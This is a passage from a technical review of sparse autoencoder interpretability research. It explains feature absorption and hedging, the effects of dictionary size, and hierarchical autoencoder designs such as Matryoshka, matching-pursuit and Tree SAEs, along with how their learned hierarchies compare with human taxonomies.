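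The scores also vary in ways that the derivation doesn't explain. With a different method of selecting the data, they were 3.8% after 5 million tokens, 1.7% after 25 million and 5.7% after 50 million. Doubling the number of active latents should reduce absorption. At 5 million tokens, it lowered the score from 3.8% to 0.1% with this method, but raised it from 2.6% to 5.3% with random data. Differences of a few percentage points may therefore be noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of the SAEBench measures and found two unfit for comparing dictionaries, but did not check the absorption score.

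First letters are also a matter of spelling rather than meaning. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, test families of concepts from WordNet, but they use "absorption" for something close to the reverse, in which the general latent replaces the specific ones. Suppose an activation contains k kinds of fruit at once, each made up of a shared fruit direction and a direction of its own with length α. If each active latent costs λ, separate latents for the kinds cost λk and leave no error. A single fruit latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The single latent is therefore cheaper if

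λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 1 and three kinds of fruit, this means λ is above 1.5. When only one kind is present, separate coding always gives a lower loss, so the result doesn't apply to an activation that contains one elephant and no other animal.

Zhang and colleagues found the predicted relation between parent and child directions in dictionaries for the small model Pythia-160M, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers. Groups of randomly chosen siblings did not reproduce it. They chose this measure after an earlier one turned out to depend mainly on family size, but they fixed it before testing new families. The result is evidence that WordNet families are reflected in a dictionary's directions, but it doesn't show how often an animal latent fails to fire on elephants.

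### Small dictionaries blend concepts

If a dictionary has no elephant latent, its animal latent can't be absorbed by one. But *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a small dictionary has another fault, in which one latent mixes two related concepts.

Take a dictionary with only one latent, and suppose that a fifth of all animal activations are about elephants. If the latent points exactly along a, it rebuilds the other animals perfectly but misses e completely for every elephant, so the average squared error is 0.2. Now tilt the latent towards e by an angle θ, and use the same direction to compute the coefficient. The average error becomes

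0.8 sin²θ + 0.2(1 − sin 2θ)

The first term is the new error for other animals, and the second is the reduced error for elephants. For small angles, the first term grows more slowly than the second shrinks, so a slight tilt always helps. The error is lowest, at 0.153, when the angle is about 13 degrees. The best single latent is therefore roughly 0.97a + 0.23e, an animal latent with some of the elephant feature mixed in. Chanin and colleagues found about the same proportion, one quarter, when they trained a dictionary with one latent on this kind of data.

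A higher sparsity penalty doesn't remove the mixture, because the tilted latent fires on the same animals as before. Mixing can also happen between concepts that don't form a hierarchy. If two concepts occur together more often than chance, the latent for one may include some of the other, although a high enough penalty can prevent this when the correlation is weak. If they occur together less often than chance, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other.

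| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | animal and elephant | animal only |
| Cause | pressure to use few latents | pressure to rebuild the activation |
| Relation between the concepts | hierarchy, or close to it | any correlation |
| Effect of elephants on the animal latent | it fires weakly or not at all | it fires more strongly |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | usually worse | better |

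To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should move away from that concept. They compared this movement with the movement in a copy trained without the new latents, and subtracted what random directions would produce. They used decoder directions because absorption changes the parent's encoder weights but not its decoder direction.

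Hedging was strongest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It declined as the dictionaries grew but was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. In one example, a newly added latent came to fire on style sheets in web page code. The old latent that changed most in response fired on "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to style sheets and other files. The old latent had apparently contained part of the more specific style sheet concept.

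It is less clear how much hedging matters in practice. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations made from known concepts, which lets researchers check directly what the latents have learned. When the concepts were more strongly correlated, the latents identified them slightly less well, while another measure of accuracy gave mixed results.

Hedging can also be hard to rule out. Zhang and colleagues argue that it doesn't explain their WordNet results because their dictionary's encoder and decoder directions are very similar, with a median cosine of 0.94. But hedging mixes the second concept into both directions about equally, so a high cosine is no evidence against it.

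### Moving latents between dictionaries

If larger dictionaries only split the concepts of smaller ones, a small dictionary would be a rough but complete summary of a larger one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving latents from one dictionary to another, which they call stitching. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

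They compared the direction of each latent in a larger dictionary with all the directions in a smaller one. For GPT-2, they classified a latent as new if its highest cosine similarity was below 0.7. Adding such a latent to the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction, so it contributed missing information. Adding a latent with a higher cosine similarity usually made the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then contained the same information twice. These latents had to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

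Compared with the 768-latent dictionary, the 1,536-latent dictionary had 657 new latents. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary had no similar latent. The smaller dictionary's average error was 3.29 where this latent was active and 2.70 on other text. The exact number of new latents depends on the threshold of 0.7, which the researchers chose after looking at the data, but the improvement in reconstruction shows that the smaller dictionary lacked something.

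Some of the other latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, so they looked like combinations rather than splits. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe every colored shape with six latents, two of which are active at a time. A large dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time, which the sparsity penalty favors. This larger dictionary has a latent for "blue square" but may have none for "blue", although the model represents the color.

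### What is inside an "Einstein" latent?

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of an existing dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words that start with a capital E.

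A human taxonomy could place Einstein under both "scientist" and "German", but not under the capital E. The capital E does fit the first-letter experiments, in which latents for particular words had absorbed the first letter. Other latents had stranger parts, such as one for the Android operating system, which split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

The meta-SAE's parts describe the original latents only roughly, accounting for 55% of the variance in their directions. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many of the parts also resembled latents in an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary of 3,072 latents, which supports the idea that latents in large dictionaries partly combine those in small ones. This doesn't show that the parts are basic units, since a meta-SAE of another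 size would presumably find different parts.

### There is no correct size

Bricken and colleagues had suggested that there is an ideal set of features, which a dictionary of unlimited size would find and smaller ones would summarise. Anthropic researchers later wrote in the company's interpretability series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that they had no clear evidence of having found the "true features". Leask and colleagues go further, concluding that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of basic features. Small dictionaries leave out concepts, while large ones combine concepts that the model can represent separately. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Their experiments cover only two fairly small models.

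The size of the dictionary affects any comparison with a human taxonomy. For the same model, a small dictionary might have a latent for "animal" with some common animals mixed in. A larger one might have latents for "animal", "dog" and "elephant", with the "animal" latent silent on dogs and elephants. A still larger one might have latents for many breeds and none that fires on all dogs. If most latents in a dictionary are about as general as "dog" or "chair", this is weak evidence that the model has a basic level like the one Rosch and colleagues found in people, because a dictionary of another size could give a different answer.

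Researchers can now often choose among several dictionary sizes. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. For four layers of each model, the sizes range from about 16,000 to 1 million latents, with targets of 10, 50 or 150 active latents.

Some results hardly depend on dictionary size. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines how latents respond when a text changes in script, wording, language or meaning, and its results for Gemma 3 27B were nearly identical with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents. But these results are averages over many latents, so they can stay the same even if the larger dictionary has replaced a general latent with a dozen specific ones. A finding about a single latent, such as one for "animal", therefore needs checking at more than one size.

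## How are dictionaries built to contain a hierarchy?

Small dictionaries blend related concepts and large ones leave gaps in the general concepts, so several groups have designed dictionaries that hold both general and specific latents. Some designs only encourage general latents to form, while others also link each specific latent to a parent. Most reduce absorption in their designers' own tests, but none of the main tests compares the latents with WordNet or another human taxonomy.

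### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named their design after Russian nesting dolls. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, these come after the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and at the end. The encoder computes all the coefficients once, as usual. The decoder then rebuilds the activation five times, each time using only the latents before one of the cut-offs, and training minimises the sum of the five errors:

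‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

Each subscript is the number of latents used. Another term revives latents that have stopped firing. This version has no penalty on activity because it keeps only the largest coefficients in each batch of tokens, averaging, for example, 40 per token.

A dictionary with three latents shows why the early latents stay general. Take the directions a for "animal" and e for "elephant" from the earlier example, and add a third direction, g, for whatever distinguishes dogs. Like the other two, g has length 1, and it is at right angles to both. The activation for a dog is then a + g. Suppose that elephants and dogs each make up 5% of the animal tokens, and that the first block has room for one latent.

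That latent has to rebuild every activation by itself. If it points along a, it misses only e for elephants and g for dogs, and its average squared error is 0.10. If it points along a + e, it rebuilds elephants perfectly but all other animals badly, and the average error is about 0.53. The first latent therefore learns the general concept, because that concept helps with more tokens.

The same loss makes absorption costly:

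| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the first latent alone, for an elephant or a dog | 1 | 2 |
| Error of the first latent alone, for another animal | 0 | 0 |
| Error of all three latents together | 0 | 0 |
| Total activity for an elephant or a dog | 2 | 1.41 |

In an ordinary SAE, only the last two rows count, so any penalty on activity favors absorption. In the nested version, absorption adds 1 to the error for every elephant and dog. If the loss also includes a penalty of λ times the total activity, absorption reduces that penalty by 0.59λ, so it lowers the total loss only when λ is above about 1.7.

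However, the first block is itself a small dictionary, so it should also tend to blend concepts. If elephants and dogs each made up a fifth of the tokens, the best single latent would be about 0.95a + 0.21e + 0.21g. The loss for the full dictionary would pull it back toward a, but perhaps not all the way. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that showing that the first latent lines up with the parent requires an extra assumption, because the average activation also contains some of every child. They calculate that if this assumption holds, a Matryoshka SAE should stop using specific latents at a lower penalty than an ordinary SAE. In the earlier example with three kinds of fruit, the threshold falls from 1.5 to 1.

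### What the nesting achieves and costs

Bussmann and colleagues first used artificial data modelled on that of Chanin and colleagues. Unlike those of an ordinary SAE, the Matryoshka SAE's parent latents stayed on when their children fired. They then used a small language model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a specific latent for each of the two names and a general latent that still fired on them.

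The main test used Gemma-2-2B and the first-letter task. Both dictionaries in this table have 65,536 latents, of which an average of 40 are active:

| | Matryoshka SAE | Same kind of SAE without nesting |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka SAE rebuilds the activations slightly less well than an ordinary SAE, and training it took about 50% longer. But its latents overlap less. When the researchers trained a meta-SAE to split latents into parts, as Leask and colleagues had done, the parts accounted for 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka SAE's directions and 55% in the ordinary SAE's.

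Further experiments suggest that the nesting itself causes the improvement. Absorption increased with three blocks instead of five. It fell slightly with ten, but the dictionary then preserved the model's predictions much less well. Absorption also increased when the researchers gave the small blocks less weight in the loss. These changes in absorption are expected, since nothing in the loss protects a general latent from a specific one in the same block. The last block of the large dictionary contains more than half of its latents, so a latent for "elephant" there could still lose cases to one for "African elephant". The advantage didn't extend to a small model trained on chess, where the board state provides a known set of true features. There, the Matryoshka SAE did about as well as other designs when few latents were active and somewhat worse when many were.

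A Matryoshka SAE divides its latents into blocks but doesn't record which latents are related. It might have a latent for "animal" in the first block and 50 latents for kinds of animals in later ones, without any links between them. Bussmann and colleagues drew trees of latents, but they built them afterwards from separate dictionaries of increasing size. They counted a latent in the larger dictionary as a child of one in the smaller dictionary if the two had similar patterns of activity on the tokens where the larger dictionary's latent was active. Some children had several parents by this rule, but the researchers displayed only the most similar parent, so the published diagrams look more like trees than the data do.

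The design is already widely used, since the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries that Bolik and colleagues tested use it. Its levels may not be stable, though. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) point out that the loss keeps early latents general but doesn't ensure that training again, or with a different sparsity, will produce the same ones.

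### Nesting by strength instead of position

A second design has the same name but works differently. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, rebuild each activation from its strongest latent, then from its two strongest, its four strongest and so on, doubling the number each time. The loss is a weighted sum of the errors:

α₁‖x − x̂₁‖² + α₂‖x − x̂₂‖² + α₃‖x − x̂₄‖² + …

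The weights are either all equal or larger for the reconstructions that use fewer latents.

Zaigrajew and colleagues rank latents by how strongly they activate on each input, whereas Bussmann and colleagues give each latent a fixed position in the dictionary. A dog latent might rank first for a close-up of a dog and thirtieth for a street scene, so no latent is fixed at a general or specific level. Zaigrajew and colleagues argue that small numbers of latents capture coarse concepts and larger numbers add detail. But the strongest latent for a picture of a poodle could just as well be the one for poodles as the one for dogs.

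The researchers tested the design on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. With about 6,100 latents and equal weights, the dictionary left 0.2% of the variance in activations for ImageNet pictures unexplained, compared with 1.1% for an ordinary SAE limited to 256 active latents. But it used more active latents, with 75% of its coefficients at zero, compared with 90% for the ordinary SAE. They also matched more than 120 latents to concepts in a vocabulary. This matching names the latents but doesn't test whether one concept is above another in a hierarchy.

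### Taking away one direction at a time

An ordinary encoder computes every coefficient from the same activation. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) replace it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that finds the coefficients one after another:

1. Compute the dot product of the activation with every direction in the dictionary.
2. Choose the direction with the largest dot product, and use that number as its coefficient.
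3. Subtract this amount of the direction from the activation.
4. Repeat the procedure with the remainder, up to a set number of steps.

Suppose an elephant's activation is 3a + 2e, and the dictionary also has a mammoth direction, which is perpendicular to the animal direction a and has a cosine of 0.6 with the elephant direction e. The activation's dot products are 3 for animal, 2 for elephant and 1.2 for mammoth. An encoder that used these numbers directly would also activate the mammoth latent. Matching pursuit chooses animal first and subtracts 3a, then chooses elephant and subtracts 2e, which leaves nothing to activate the mammoth latent.

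After each subtraction, the remainder r is at a right angle to the direction d that the algorithm has just chosen. If d has length 1,

d · (r − (d · r)d) = d · r − d · r = 0

This guarantee covers only the latest choice, although Costa and colleagues found that the remainders were often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier choices too. They designed the method for a structure they call conditional orthogonality, in which concepts on different levels are perpendicular but concepts on the same level may overlap. They base this on the geometry of Park and colleagues, but in that geometry the step from animal to elephant, not elephant itself, is perpendicular to animal. The second latent in the example therefore represents what distinguishes elephants from other animals, rather than elephants as a whole.

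The algorithm has no rule that general concepts come first. If the activation were 2a + 3e, it would choose e before a. Absorption can also still occur. If the dictionary contains the merged direction (a + e)/√2, the activation a + e has a dot product of 1.41 with it and only 1 with a. The algorithm then chooses the merged direction, which leaves no animal component for the animal latent to represent.

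Costa and colleagues tested the design on artificial activations made from 20 concepts. Eleven were parents, and three of these had three children each. Ordinary SAEs absorbed the parents into the children. The Matryoshka SAE kept the two levels separate but made siblings point partly away from each other, unlike in the true structure. Only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the levels and the relations between siblings, though it began to fail when siblings were very similar.

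On four image models, the matching-pursuit SAE explained more variance than other designs with the same number of active latents. Its directions overlapped more across the whole dictionary, but those it used for any one input overlapped less. These results show that choosing directions in sequence is efficient, but not that the sequence runs from general to specific. Costa and colleagues trained on ImageNet pictures but didn't compare the latents with ImageNet's hierarchy. They present the design as a way to study a particular kind of structure, not as a generally better SAE.

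A dictionary can also be built from a human taxonomy. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) uses a similar step-by-step method, but its dictionary consists of vectors for human concepts, including the differences between a synset and its parent. The output follows the human hierarchy by design, so the match does not show how the image model organises concepts.

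### A small dictionary under each latent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the links into the network. Their group includes Park, and the design follows the idea that the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a step from dog to corgi. A top-level dictionary has latents for general concepts, and each of these has a small dictionary of its own:

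x̂ = Σ (zⱼdⱼ + UⱼSⱼ(Vⱼx))

The sum runs over the 32 top-level latents with the largest coefficients zⱼ. For each one, the matrix Vⱼ compresses the activation to four or eight numbers. The small dictionary Sⱼ, which has 16 or 64 sublatents, keeps only the strongest, and Uⱼ converts the result back to full size. If the dog latent is off, the network doesn't run that latent's small dictionary, so the corgi sublatent can't fire without its parent.

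The main part of the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1‖x − x̂ₜₒₚ‖²

where x̂ₜₒₚ uses only the top-level latents. The second term plays a similar role to the first block's error in a Matryoshka SAE, since without it a top-level latent could serve merely as a switch for its sublatents. Two smaller penalties discourage duplicate latents and excess activity.

Muchane and colleagues trained the design on a billion activations from Gemma 2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. The design reconstructed the activations much better than a standard SAE with the same number of top-level latents, and it needed little extra computation. We would expect some improvement because each of the 32 active latents can add a sublatent, which gives the design up to twice as many coefficients. The design also showed less absorption on the first-letter test.

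The researchers also looked for duplicate latents in different languages. They had a language model translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. For each pair of languages, they counted the latents that appeared in only one of the two sets, which could range from 0 to 16. For English and French, this count averaged 8.4 with the hierarchical SAE and 9.8 with the standard one, and the other five language pairs showed similar reductions. This suggests that the top-level latents are somewhat more general, though about half of them still changed with the language.

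The evidence for the hierarchy itself consists of examples. One top-level latent fires on marriage, with sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage. Another fires on airports, with sublatents for US airports, the word "airport" and the size of airports. The researchers also mention a latent for the San Francisco Bay Area with a sublatent for Stanford. US airports are a kind of airport, but divorce is not a kind of marriage, and Stanford is a place in the Bay Area. The design ensures that a sublatent fires only when its parent does, which is compatible with almost any relation between a subject and something more specific within it.

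The gate also has a drawback. If the dog latent wrongly fails to fire on a text about corgis, the corgi sublatent can't fire either. And while a sublatent can't stop its own parent from firing, a top-level latent for "dog" could still absorb cases from a top-level latent for "animal".

Each sublatent belongs to one parent. A concept with two parents, such as WordNet's piano, would need two separate sublatents.

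Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, come closer to comparing a model's hierarchy with a human one. They train an image model with human labels for broad concepts, then apply a similar two-level SAE to its internal vectors to find finer ones. On a dataset of artificial kitchen scenes, they compare the results with a prepared list of ingredients, such as apple, and variants, such as red apple. The model trained on the discovered concepts averaged 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for variants. The score is the chance that an example with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The averages include only discovered concepts that matched a list entry with a score above 0.7, which keeps them high. People supplied the broad concepts, so the SAE only had to find the lower levels.

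### A forest that changes during training

A designer can also let the links between latents form during training. In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) train four dictionaries together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each dictionary must rebuild the activation on its own. Most latents have a parent in the next smaller dictionary, and these links form many separate trees, which the researchers call a forest.

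Two mechanisms tie children to their parents. The first adds a term to the loss for each parent:

0.01 × ‖parent's contribution − sum of its children's contributions‖²

A latent's contribution is its direction multiplied by its coefficient. The term is large if the parent is active but none of its children are, or the reverse. The second mechanism randomly replaces a parent's contribution with the sum of its children's contributions, at a rate of 5%, while the smaller dictionary rebuilds the activation. The children therefore have to be able to substitute for their parent.

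Every 5,000 training steps, the links are updated so that each latent's parent is the latent in the smaller dictionary with the most similar encoder weights. The 20% with the weakest similarity get no parent, since some concepts may not fit into a hierarchy. The firing patterns of parents and children matched less well when every latent had to have a parent, and also when the links were fixed early in training.

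In this design, a child latent replaces its parent instead of adding to it. The elephant latent in a larger dictionary can contain the whole animal direction, because that dictionary has to reconstruct the elephant without using the smaller ones. The animal latent can still activate, because it belongs to a different dictionary that also has to reconstruct the elephant. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the splitting of latents as useful information about the hierarchy, while Bussmann and colleagues try to prevent it.

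They compared the forest with four dictionaries trained separately and linked afterwards by the same similarity rule. The results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 18 of Qwen3-4B were as follows:

| | Forest, Gemma | Linked afterwards, Gemma | Forest, Qwen3 | Linked afterwards, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the child's inputs on which the parent fires | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Share of the parent's inputs on which a given child fires | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
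| Mismatch between a parent firing and any of its children firing | 21.3 | 36.1 | 28.7 | 46.4 |

When a child fired, its parent did not fire in almost a quarter of cases in Gemma and about two thirds in Qwen3. The Qwen3 figure is hard to reconcile with a relation like "every elephant is an animal". The forest outperformed the comparison in both models, which is why Luo and colleagues describe the results as consistent, but most of Qwen3's links fail the basic test of class inclusion.

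The forest explained about as much variance as the separate dictionaries. At the largest size, its absorption score was 7.8%, half of theirs (15.6%), although reducing absorption wasn't an explicit aim.

To judge meaning, Luo and colleagues gave the language model Qwen3-Max text examples for 5,000 pairs of latents and asked whether one latent's concept was a more specific version of the other's. The model accepted more pairs from the forest than from the dictionaries linked afterwards. The researchers didn't ask it which latent was the parent, so a pair with parent and child reversed could still pass. In one of their trees, a latent for time divides into daily and longer timescales, and the daily one divides further into words such as "today", the word "day", and parts of the day. The last two divisions follow wording as much as meaning.

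### When firing together is not enough

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows why a high rate of joint firing doesn't make one latent the parent of another. In a dictionary for GPT-2 small, one latent fired mainly on time words such as "today" and "morning", but it also fired weakly whenever a latent for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. The politics latent therefore counted as a perfect child of the time latent under the usual rule. Another latent had no recognisable meaning but fired on about 20% of all tokens, and it counted as the parent of many unrelated latents.

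Their remedy is a reconstruction condition, which requires the parent's direction to help rebuild the child's concept. To estimate the direction of that concept, they train a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which the child fires. If p is the probe's direction, the score for a pair is

min(p · d_child, p · d_parent)

with all directions at length 1. For an elephant, p would be (a + e)/√2. An animal latent along a and an elephant latent along e each have a dot product of 0.71 with it, so the pair scores 0.71. If the supposed parent is a time latent perpendicular to both a and e, the score is 0, however often the two fire together.

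Similarity of direction doesn't work alone either. The probe for a latent that fired on "Monday" was more similar to a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" than to the time latent, so this condition would have given Monday the wrong parent. Cao and colleagues require both conditions, so that the parent covers the child's cases and shares some of its meaning.

Tree SAE enforces the first condition with a gate. Its latents are divided into levels, and each has one parent on an earlier level or attaches directly to an artificial root. If the parent is off, the child's coefficient becomes zero. For the second condition, Tree SAE uses a nested loss like that of a Matryoshka SAE, in which the first level must rebuild the activation alone, then the first two levels together, and so on. Its designers show mathematically, for a simplified case with two latents, that this loss prevents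 the parent from being irrelevant to the child's concept. The loss can still lead the parent to learn the child's concept itself.

During training, the program moves children that have stopped firing to new parents. It gives each possible parent a capacity, which is the total reconstruction error on the tokens where that parent fires. Each child then goes to the parent with the most capacity per child, counting the new one. If two parents have capacities of 90 and 40, the first child goes to the first parent. The second child does too, because 90/2 is more than 40. The third goes to the other parent, because 90/3 is less than 40. A moved latent's place in the tree therefore depends at first on where the dictionary makes large errors, and any meaning it shares with its new parent has to develop in later training.

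Cao and colleagues compared the designs on GPT-2 small, with about 24,600 latents in each dictionary. They counted a pair as hierarchical if the directions of both parent and child were among the five closest to the child's probe. Tree SAE had substantially more such pairs than the Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs. The comparison favors Tree SAE, because they designed it to meet the conditions that the test measures. They also identified the other designs' links by searching for latents that fire together, a method they had already shown to be unreliable. However, Tree SAE still did better when they used the same search on it.

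The other results depend less on the paper's definition. Tree SAE and the Matryoshka SAE had similarly low absorption, but Tree SAE reconstructed the activations better. Matching pursuit reconstructed them best, but it had more absorption than an ordinary SAE and its latents were harder to interpret. This fits the example above, in which choosing the strongest direction first favors a merged latent. It also suggests that success on 20 artificial concepts didn't carry over to a language model.

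Tree SAE has more latents that never fire than the other designs do, and some of its links still violate the reconstruction condition. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they cover different cases. But the test of meaning uses probes the researchers trained on the latents' own activity. If an "elephant" latent actually fires on large grey objects, its probe will point toward large grey objects, and the parent-child pair can pass the test without matching any human category.

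### What each design fixes in advance

| Design | Imposed | Learned | How one identifies a parent | Two parents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE with nested blocks | order and size of the blocks | which concepts are in each block | afterwards, from joint firing | yes |
| Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity | how many of the strongest latents must rebuild the activation | directions and their strength on each input | no rule | no links |
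| Matching-pursuit SAE | choosing directions one at a time from the remainder | directions and the order of choice | no built-in rule | no links |
| Hierarchical SAE | two levels, and a gated small dictionary for each parent | meaning of parents and sublatents | from the small dictionary's place in the network | no |
| Feature forest | four levels, and no parent for 20% of latents | directions and links | from similar encoder weights, updated during training | no |
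| Tree SAE | levels and a gate on every child | directions and links | from the assignment made during training | no |

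## Would a person recognise the hierarchies these dictionaries learn?

A person would recognise many of the individual links, but the hierarchies as a whole are shallow and patchy. Grandien and colleagues ran the same tests on six kinds of dictionary, using images. Most produced only two levels, with a general latent above a set of specific ones, and an ordinary SAE did better on some tests than designs meant to contain a hierarchy. Studies that compare latents directly with human categories are more encouraging, but they mostly show that matching latents exist, not that they form the right tree.

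### How joint activation becomes a graph

Most designs don't record which latents are related, so researchers have to work out the links afterwards. Grandien and colleagues use a method that Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *CFM*, a paper on making image models interpretable. For each pair of latents, it takes P(parent active | child active), the share of the child's images on which the parent also fires, and adds a link if this share reaches a threshold, which Grandien and colleagues set at 0.9. In this invented example, a bird latent fires on 2,000 of 10,000 images and a sky latent on 5,000:

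| Possible child | Possible parent | Images with the child | Images with both | Share | Link at 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | bird | 200 | 190 | 0.95 | yes |
| bird | sparrow | 2,000 | 190 | 0.10 | no |
| nest | bird | 300 | 240 | 0.80 | no |
| sparrow | sky | 200 | 184 | 0.92 | yes |

Sparrow becomes a child of bird, but bird doesn't become a child of sparrow, because most pictures of birds don't show sparrows. Nest would also become a child of bird at 0.75, the threshold Wittenmayer and colleagues chose after looking at the resulting hierarchies. In the last row, sparrow wrongly becomes a child of sky, only because photographs of sparrows usually include some sky.

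The actual method also weights each image by the child latent's strength on it. If the sparrow latent has a strength of 1 on the ten images without the bird latent and 5 on the other 190, the weighted share is 950/960, or 0.99.

Grandien and colleagues then clean up the graph. They remove small isolated groups, as well as latents with so many children that they probably fire on almost anything. If animal is above bird and bird is above sparrow, they also delete the direct link from animal to sparrow.

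The threshold limits what the later tests can find. If an animal latent does not activate on half of all elephant pictures, the share is about 0.5 and the graph has no link between animal and elephant. Scores for the remaining links cannot detect links that are missing because of this kind of absorption.

### What a good hierarchy should satisfy

A child should be more specific than its parent. To measure this without human labels, Grandien and colleagues look at how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other:

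coherence = Σ aᵢaⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) / Σ aᵢaⱼ

Both sums run over pairs of images. The number aᵢ is the latent's strength on image i, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and eᵢ is the image model's vector for that image. A poodle latent should have high coherence because pictures of poodles resemble each other, and an animal latent should have lower coherence.

Their main requirements are as follows:

| Requirement | Measure |
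|---|---|
| The child is more specific than the parent | share of links where coherence(parent) < coherence(child) |
| Siblings are alike | average cosine between the siblings' typical images, each an average over a latent's top 20 |
| The parent is active whenever the child is | P(parent active \| child active) |
| The parent is at least as strong as the child | P(a_parent ≥ a_child \| both active) |
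| The parent usually appears in a specific form | P(at least one child active \| parent active) |
| Parent and child strengths rise together | rank correlation between a_parent and the strongest child's activation, on images where a child is active |

They don't expect every image to meet these conditions. For example, a model may assign higher confidence to a picture showing an egg than to it showing anything related to chickens, so the egg latent can reasonably activate more strongly than its parent.

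Grandien and colleagues checked the measures of specificity and sibling similarity against ImageNet's hierarchy. They treated each human category as a perfect latent, with a strength of 1 on the category's images and 0 on all others. The child was more coherent than its parent in 94% of pairs, and the average similarity between siblings was 0.86.

The measure therefore puts clean human categories in the right order, but this result was almost guaranteed. Suppose a parent category consists of two equally large groups, with an average similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0.6 between them. Half of all image pairs cross the boundary, so the parent's coherence is about 0.7, lower than the 0.8 of each child. The check also leaves out latents that fire on unrelated images. Such a latent has low coherence, so it counts as very general even though it corresponds to no concept.

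### Mostly two levels

The six dictionaries had about 6,100 latents each. Grandien and colleagues trained them on vectors from CLIP and from DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels or text. They also used Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model that handles both text and images. The images came from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned pictures from the web. These are the graphs for CLIP, averaged over three training runs:

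| Dictionary | Latents in the graph | Links | Latents on the third level or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| SAE with separate groups of latents | 974 | 2,641 | 3 |
| Matryoshka SAE with nested blocks | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
| Hierarchical SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary SAE isn't designed to be hierarchical, yet about a third of its latents formed a graph in which siblings were alike and children were usually more specific than their parents. Its weakness was that children often didn't fire when their parent did, and that parents and children fired with inconsistent strengths.

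The Matryoshka SAE with nested blocks had more consistent activations, which fits the reduced absorption that Bussmann and colleagues found in a language model. But its children were more specific than their parents only about as often as expected by chance. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to the latents that fired together being mostly rather abstract, so that neither latent in a pair was clearly more general.

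Only the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity had many latents below the second level. Some of its reconstructions may use all 6,144 latents, so training may do less to switch off a general latent when a specific one fires. But the extra depth is less impressive than it looks in the table. About 1,700 of its latents nearly duplicated their closest sibling, in that more than half of the images that activated either latent activated both. Specificity also increased clearly between the first and second levels but hardly at all below that. On DINOv2, the advantage in depth was much smaller, with 16% of the graph's latents on the third level or lower, compared with 12% for the ordinary SAE.

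The graphs had similar sizes in all three training runs. Grandien and colleagues take this as a sign that the structure is stable, but two graphs of the same size can contain quite different links.

### When the design imposes the hierarchy

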